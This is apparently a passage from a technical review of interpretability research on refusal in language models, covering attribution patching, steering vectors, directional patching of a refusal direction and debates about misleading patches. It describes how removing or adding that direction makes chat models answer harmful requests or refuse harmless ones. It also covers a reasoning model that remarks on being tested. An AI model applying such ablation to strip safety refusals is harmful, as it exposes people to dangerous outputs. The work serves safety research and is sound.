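A single gradient for each receiving component can be used to estimate the effects of all the connections into it. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024), Syed, Rager and Conmy used these estimates to discard the least important connections. They report that this found task-specific subnetworks, or circuits, better than existing automated methods.

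An attention head has three kinds of input. Its queries and keys determine how much each position attends to the others, and its values determine what the head copies from them. Treating these inputs as separate destinations for a signal shows whether the signal changes where the head attends or what it copies.

### Scoring every token of an answer

A first-token measure leaves out most of what a model writes. Cheng and colleagues extended the estimates to whole answers in their study of steering. They added a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at one layer and at every token position. They computed their main vector from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Depending on its sign, it made the models refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, and kept only the prompts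 on which steering changed the response as intended.

Comparing the steered and unsteered answers directly would not work, because after the first few words the two runs would contain different text. Cheng and colleagues solved this with a fixed answer:

1. They generated an answer with the steering vector and saved it.
2. They fed the model the prompt followed by the saved answer, whatever the model would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. They did it with and without the vector, so both runs read the same tokens at the same positions.
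3. At each position in the answer, they noted which next token the steered run preferred and which the unsteered run preferred. The measure was the difference between the logits of these two tokens.
4. They skipped positions where both runs preferred the same token, since the difference there is zero by definition.
5. At the remaining positions, they estimated the effect of every connection with integrated gradients, raising the strength of the vector in ten steps, and then averaged the effects.

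They repeated the procedure with the unsteered answer as the fixed text, to measure how connections move the model back towards its ordinary behaviour. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler score for whole answers to arithmetic problems: the log-probability of the complete answer to one problem minus that of the complete answer to the same problem with a flipped sign. For refusal, this score would partly reflect the topic of the request, as the likelihood of a fixed continuation does.

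In Gemma 2 2B, the most likely next token differed between the steered and unsteered runs at about 40,000 of 154,000 positions, so skipping the rest removes most of the text. The vector may still have changed the probabilities at the skipped positions, so the researchers also tried a measure based on the whole distribution over next tokens. That measure produced circuits that worked about as well.

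Refusals are short, and in the data for Llama 3.2 3B, compliant answers made up about 90 per cent of the answer tokens. If every token has the same weight, the averages mostly describe how the model continues a compliant answer. Even within a refusal, a difference at the fortieth token may reflect the wording rather than the decision to refuse. Averaging within each answer first, and reporting early and late tokens separately, would make the scores easier to interpret.

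### How much of the steering effect a circuit recovers

Estimates for single connections don't add up reliably, so Cheng and colleagues tested each selected group by intervention. Their faithfulness ratio compares full steering with steering through the group alone, while every other connection keeps its unsteered value:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(unsteered)] / [m(fully steered) − m(unsteered)]

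Here m is the average logit difference. The table lists how many connections each model needed for an average score of 0.85, counting only those from the steered layer onwards.

| Model | Connections available | Connections needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The connections left out of a circuit scored near zero, whatever the circuit's size. In Gemma and Llama, random groups twice as large as the faithful circuits scored below 0.1. These controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary tenth of the model would have done equally well. The prompts for choosing the connections and for testing them came from the same two collections, which could make the scores somewhat too high. But circuits built from only one of the four combinations of prompt and answer type also worked well in most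 cases.

In Gemma and Llama, the researchers then trained two more steering vectors using other methods. The new vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 would mean the same direction. But their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and a circuit found with one vector transmitted most of the effect of another. The researchers added all the vectors at the same layer, so the result provides little evidence about steering at other layers.

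Almost none of the strongest connections led to queries or keys. To test whether steering depends on changes in attention, Cheng and colleagues first ran each generation step without the vector, then reused the attention weights from every layer in the steered run. Freezing the attention weights this way reduced the success of steering by 8.83 per cent on average, and by 3 to 15 per cent in individual tests. Freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64 per cent. Steering therefore works mostly by changing what heads copy rather than where they attend.

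This circuit carries an added steering vector, and it may not be the circuit that produces natural refusal. When a model refuses without steering, heads have to detect the harmful content and move information about it to the template tokens. Steering doesn't require these steps, because the experimenter adds the vector at every position, including the last. The search also left out everything before the steered layer, where much of the detection could take place. Attention patterns could therefore be essential to natural refusal even if they hardly matter for steering. Leong and colleagues did find that some heads shift attention towards the template on harmful requests. To compare the two circuits, an experimenter could take the connections found by steering and patch them between unsteered runs on matched harmful and harmless prompts.

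### Estimates inside a three-step search

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses attribution patching on natural refusals, as the middle step of a search. The experimenters started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways. One method imitated example answers, another imitated answers that included reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third, called ORPO, learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each of the nine resulting models, they used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and proceeded as follows:

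1. They patched the residual stream at each layer exactly and selected the five layers with the largest effects.
2. They estimated the effects of the heads and MLP blocks in those layers.
3. They patched the MLP blocks and the five highest-scoring heads exactly.

The final step matters because the estimates sometimes had a different sign from the exact effects. The middle step saves little computing time for a first-token measure. Five layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain 160 heads, so patching each one on 256 pairs requires 40,960 short runs, which take minutes.

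The exact effects are N/TE in logit-difference units. A positive value means the component's activation on the harmful prompt promotes refusal, and a negative value means it works against refusal.

| Model | Example answers | Answers with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30 dominates, −0.33 | The MLP block in layer 31 dominates, +0.90 | Effects spread over MLP blocks |
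| Gemma-2-9B | All components similar, within +0.24 to +0.47 | Uneven MLP effects, from −0.44 to +0.25; heads near zero | All components similar, within +0.24 to +0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP blocks dominate | MLP blocks dominate, the strongest at −0.36 | MLP blocks dominate, the strongest at +0.48 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest effect moved from an attention head to MLP blocks. The same head worked against refusal under all three methods, but its effect shrank from −0.33 to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. When the experimenters resampled the prompt pairs, the leading component stayed among the top five in at least 95 per cent of the samples in seven of the nine models. In the other two, the Gemma models trained on example answers or with ORPO, it stayed there in only about 80 per cent of the samples, and the rest of the ranking also changed considerably between samples.

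Llama is the only one of the three models with this shift, and the training method may not be the only cause. ORPO needed paired answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The comparison also favours MLP blocks, because it compares a whole block with just one of the 32 attention heads in a layer. Patching each layer's attention output as a whole would be fairer.

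The published formula for the estimates multiplies the activation difference by the gradient of the raw logit difference, without dividing by the gap between the runs. That gap is negative, because the logit difference is lower on harmless prompts. Taken literally, the formula gives a component that promotes refusal a negative estimate, even though its exact effect is positive. The missing division could explain some of the flipped signs that *Beyond Shallow Alignment* interprets as evidence of nonlinear behaviour in the MLP blocks, unless the experimenters' code divides by the gap.

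### Late peaks and patches near the output

In all nine models, the layers with the largest effects were late in the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* interprets these late layers as carrying out refusals after earlier layers have recognised the harm. The method description doesn't specify which token positions the experimenters patched, so it is unclear how strongly the results support this interpretation.

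The results are consistent with a patch at the final position alone. Layer 31 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so its MLP block can affect the first answer token only at the final position, and its effect of +0.90 means that the patch included that position. Patching all positions of two equally long prompts would have given every layer a score of 1, but the scores varied, with a low point at layer 12 in two of the Llama models.

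In that case, a late peak is largely guaranteed, as it was at the last position in the map of Llama-2-7b-chat, because the score must reach exactly 1 after the last layer and little computation remains just before that layer. The depth at which the scores begin to rise is more informative. In the Llama models trained on example answers and with ORPO, the scores began to rise soon after layer 12.

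Selecting the five highest-scoring layers carries this bias into the component search. The search then finds heads and MLP blocks that help write the first token and misses earlier ones that might detect harm or pass a signal through the template. The six heads that Arditi and Obeso found in Llama-2-7b-chat were in layers 5 to 10, and later heads depended on Frank's early heads. A search restricted to the last layers would have missed them all. The shift from a head to MLP blocks in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore evidence about the final steps before the answer, and the training methods may have changed the earlier steps in other ways.

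Pairs of harmless prompts whose answers begin with different words would be a useful control. If their scores rise at the same depth as the refusal pairs' scores, the rise reflects how the model chooses a first word in general. If the refusal scores rise several layers earlier, those earlier layers are the better place to look for components specific to refusal.

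## Patching one direction within an activation

Patching a whole activation copies all the information it carries, such as the topic of the request, its wording and whether it is harmful. To test one of these separately, an experimenter has to replace only the part of the vector that represents it. These experiments usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

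### The refusal direction

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from two averages. Let μ be the average activation over a set of harmful prompts at one layer and token position, and ν the average over harmless prompts at the same place. The difference in means is

r = μ − ν

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1. The projection r̂ · a measures how far an activation a extends along that direction. A directional patch gives the base run the source run's projection and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

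a_patched = a_base + (r̂ · a_source − r̂ · a_base) r̂

For example, suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (3, 9). Their projections onto r̂ are 2 and 9, so the patch adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation and produces (6.2, 6.6). Patching from the bomb prompt into the pie prompt gives the direction's sufficiency effect S, and patching the other way gives its necessity effect N.

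The patch into harmless runs adds exactly r when averaged over the prompts that define r. Adding r to a harmless run is therefore a directional patch without the differences between individual prompts. Removing the component is a form of ablation and does not measure N, because it sets the projection to zero, which may not be its value on harmless prompts. If the projection averages 20 on harmless prompts and 80 on harmful ones, patching a harmful run lowers it by about 60, while removal lowers it by 80.

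Arditi and colleagues turned to this direction after looking for a refusal circuit. Using activation patching, path patching and attribution patching, they found a rough outline of one but learned little about how refusal works. In retrospect, this made sense to them because fine-tuning seems to adjust existing circuits rather than build new ones. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing a single direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

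They computed a candidate r at every layer and every template position after the request, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then used separate validation prompts to choose the candidate that influenced refusal most strongly while having little effect on other behaviour. The chosen direction controls refusal, but it could represent harm or danger rather than the decision to refuse.

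### How a directional patch can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a directional patch can change the output even when patching the whole activation does not. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the second. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0). A full patch produces (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

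Now patch along the direction (1, 1), which has to be divided by √2 to give it a length of 1. The source projection is 1/√2 and the base projection is 0, so the patched activation is

(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The patch changes the output from 0 to 0.5, although the second number, which determines the output, was 0 in both runs. The runs differ in the first number, which has no influence on the output, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second number. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. Patching along either direction alone has no effect here.

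The same numbers could also describe an activation containing two directions whose effects normally cancel, because patching along (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5) and an output of −0.5. These directions would resemble the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found among later components. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs are possible but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain one.

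The hidden activations inside an MLP block can contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied prompts that differed in whether the correct name came before or after the repeated one. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table gives the fall in the model's preference for the correct name. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

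| What they patched | MLP hidden activation, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the entire activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction has a similar effect in all three tests. No direction in that stream was disconnected from every later component, so the researchers removed the part that the three name mover heads could not use in their queries. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction there with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is weak evidence that the MLP stores the information.

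The refusal direction r is less prone to this problem for two reasons. First, it lies in the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers contribute at a position, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position. Second, it is a difference in means, so it has no component along any direction whose average projection is the same on harmful and harmless prompts, and a patch along r cannot activate such a direction. In the example with two numbers, the difference in means is (1, 0), and patching along it correctly does nothing. This protection doesn't extend to later nonlinear computation, as Grant and colleagues demonstrate with a small network, or to adding r at other positions and layers.

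### The reply and the checks

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions and regard them as facts about how networks distribute information. Natural activations usually vary along disconnected directions too, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues argue that removing a direction's disconnected part can make a good direction fail. Their example is a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Both sides agree that the third number carries the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that direction raises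 the output only to 1.8.

This result depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the output to 5. But the direction (1, 1, 0), which Makelov and colleagues constructed to be misleading, then also passes the test. The output uses only one combination of the three hidden numbers, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. The example therefore shows that the test can accept a misleading direction, not that it rejects good ones.

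Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching along the MLP direction changed which name the model predicted in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large for one component, since three such components could reverse the answer. The two groups are measuring different things, and a direction can contribute to a prediction without being able to change it alone. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may not work for any other fact. The name-completion experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects and sentence templates.

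For a study of refusal, the exchange suggests several checks:

- Patch the whole activation at the same place. If only the directional patch has an effect, the experimenter needs to explain what cancels it in the full patch.
- Remove any part of the direction that later layers cannot use, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again.
- Compare how well the removed and remaining parts separate harmful from harmless prompts. If only the removed part separates them, the patch probably relies on a dormant direction.
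- As with any large effect, test on held-out prompts and compare with random directions of equal size.

### Harmfulness and refusal in one direction

A direction can pass all these checks and still combine two concepts. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a contrast between the two sets varies harmfulness and refusal together. Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector H to the average activation and refusing adds a vector F. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones, then

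r = H + (p − q) F

With p = 0.98 and q = 0.02, r is H + 0.96F, so a patch along r changes both H and F. Comparing refused with answered requests among harmful prompts alone would isolate F, if the model answers enough of them and the two groups are otherwise alike.

Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that the harmfulness and refusal vectors differ. Harmfulness dominates at the last token of the request and refusal at the last chat-template token, so the mixture in r depends on where the experimenter computes the averages. Steering along the harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse, so a rise in refusals doesn't show which one the experimenter changed. The result of Arditi and colleagues is therefore compatible with a direction that makes a request look harmful, one that triggers refusal directly, or a mixture. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by adding a question about harm.

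### One direction or several

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that mediate refusal, as well as whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all positively weighted mixtures of a few directions. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles are not necessarily independent under intervention. Later layers can combine them nonlinearly, so changing the projection along one may alter the effect of the other.

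In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and other non-compliance. These included crime, hate speech, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some directions nearly coincided, such as those for crime and hate speech (cosine similarity 0.92), while others had little in common, such as those for general safety refusals and incomplete requests (0.13).

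They then steered Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B along each direction on 200 test prompts. Half the prompts were harmful and half harmless, and the unsteered model refused half of each. Stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with nearly the same trade-off for most directions. The exceptions were the non-safety directions from one dataset, to which the models responded more gradually. The directions differed mainly in the style of the responses they produced. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced responses emphasizing that it is not a person.

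Joad and colleagues attribute the similar trade-offs to a core of features that all categories share, plus many specialised features that affect style. They identified these with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. This explanation is plausible, but strong steering also hides differences. At one strong setting, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma refuse all the harmful prompts and 97 per cent of the harmless ones, which leaves other directions little room to have a different effect. Even a small overlap between directions matters at that strength, because pushing an activation 100 units along the incomplete-request direction also moves it about 13 units along the general safety direction.

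An experimenter could subtract the shared part from each category's direction and patch along the remainder, using projections from real prompts instead of a chosen strength. If this still changed whether the model refused, the category would have a separate route to refusal. If it changed only the wording of the refusal, that would favour one shared route with different styles.

Khindkar and Povarova tested the effect on wording more directly. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B already refused, such as requests to reveal its system prompt, and added the average difference in activations between harmful and ordinary prompts. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of them, but it now cited preventing harm as its reason instead of being a language model. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 7.11 per 100 tokens at the direction's natural size and to 10.37 at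 twice that size, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of matched size. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much weaker effect. Each measurement used only ten prompts, but the random controls make chance an unlikely explanation. Researchers who measure refusal with a first-token score or a list of refusal phrases can therefore mistake a change in wording for a change in the decision.

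### Shifting the component in both directions

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be a safety failure. They computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which disclosures the models refused. Refused posts had a larger projection onto this direction than answered ones in 88 to 93 per cent of comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B and 73 to 90 per cent in Phi-4-mini, depending on the dataset.

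They then asked why guidance written with clinicians made models refuse less. The guidance lowered the average projection on the refusal direction by g. They subtracted g in runs without the guidance and added it back in runs with it. Both interventions are averaged directional patches, with the guided and unguided prompts in place of the harmful and harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates on posts from an online support forum. The guided prompts for these posts also included labels describing each post.

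| Condition | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| No guidance, g subtracted | 15.2% | 14.9% |
| Guidance | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Guidance, g added back | 10.5% | 0.5% |

In Phi-4-mini, subtracting g reproduced 60 per cent of the fall in refusals, and adding it back reversed 26 per cent. These are the normalised sufficiency and necessity effects of the shift, and the gap between them is an interaction between the shift and everything else the guidance changes. Random shifts of equal size did not reproduce the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting g reproduced 57 per cent of the fall, but random shifts had comparable effects, and adding g back restored no refusals. Without the random shifts and the reverse patch, an experimenter would have concluded that both models work the same way.

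The average shift can also be too large for some prompts. On another set of posts, adding g back in Phi-4-mini raised refusals to 47.0 per cent, above the 37.4 per cent without guidance. Patching each post with its own projection from the matched run would show whether averaging caused the overshoot, or whether other effects of the guidance increase refusals.

The direction did not mediate the guidance's effect on reply quality. When Goel and colleagues added g back for the forum posts, refusals partly returned, but the other improvements remained. A model judge flagged risks in only 3.7 per cent of Phi-4-mini's replies, compared with 44.7 per cent without guidance.

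Goel and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B greatly reduced refusals, while removing a random direction did not. Joad and colleagues had found a weaker effect from removing the refusal direction in the same model and suggested that redundant paths survived. The two groups used different prompts and computed their directions separately, so the disagreement may come more from the choice of direction than from the model's structure.

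### Holding the refusal component fixed

A directional intervention can also show how much of another intervention's effect passes through the refusal direction. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that sometimes remarks that it is being tested. Suppressing neurons associated with these remarks also made the model refuse less. Refusal may have fallen because the remarks disappeared from the model's reasoning, because its internal recognition of tests weakened, or because the same neurons write directly to the refusal direction.

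To isolate the direct write, they repeated the intervention while protecting the refusal component. If o is an MLP block's ordinary output and Δ is the change that the intervention makes to it, the protected output is

o + Δ − (r̂ · Δ) r̂

The last term cancels the part of Δ along the refusal direction and leaves the rest. On an agent benchmark, the protected intervention suppressed remarks about testing roughly as well as the ordinary one but preserved more refusals.

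Feng and colleagues divided the fall in refusals into three parts, using 440 questions from another benchmark with three runs each. The write to the refusal direction accounted for 48 to 57 per cent, depending on how many neurons they suppressed. The missing remarks accounted for at most 4 to 10 per cent, with intervals that included zero. Other internal changes, possibly including weaker recognition of tests, accounted for the remaining 39 to 47 per cent.

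The estimate of about half is a necessity effect, because the rest of the intervention was active in both compared runs. Changing only the neurons' refusal component, with their other output left alone, would give the sufficiency effect, which could be larger or smaller. The estimate also covers only what these neurons write directly to the refusal direction. The protected output starts from o as computed in the altered run, so if the intervention leads later heads or MLP blocks to write less along r̂, that loss counts among the other internal changes. The refusal direction as a whole could therefore carry more than half of the effect.

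The result also depends on the choice of direction. Feng and colleagues used a separate difference in means for each layer. When they used a single direction from one layer instead, two of the estimates were 35 and 55 per cent. They acknowledge that differences in means do not capture every direction that mediates refusal, so some of the remaining effect may pass through refusal directions they did not protect.
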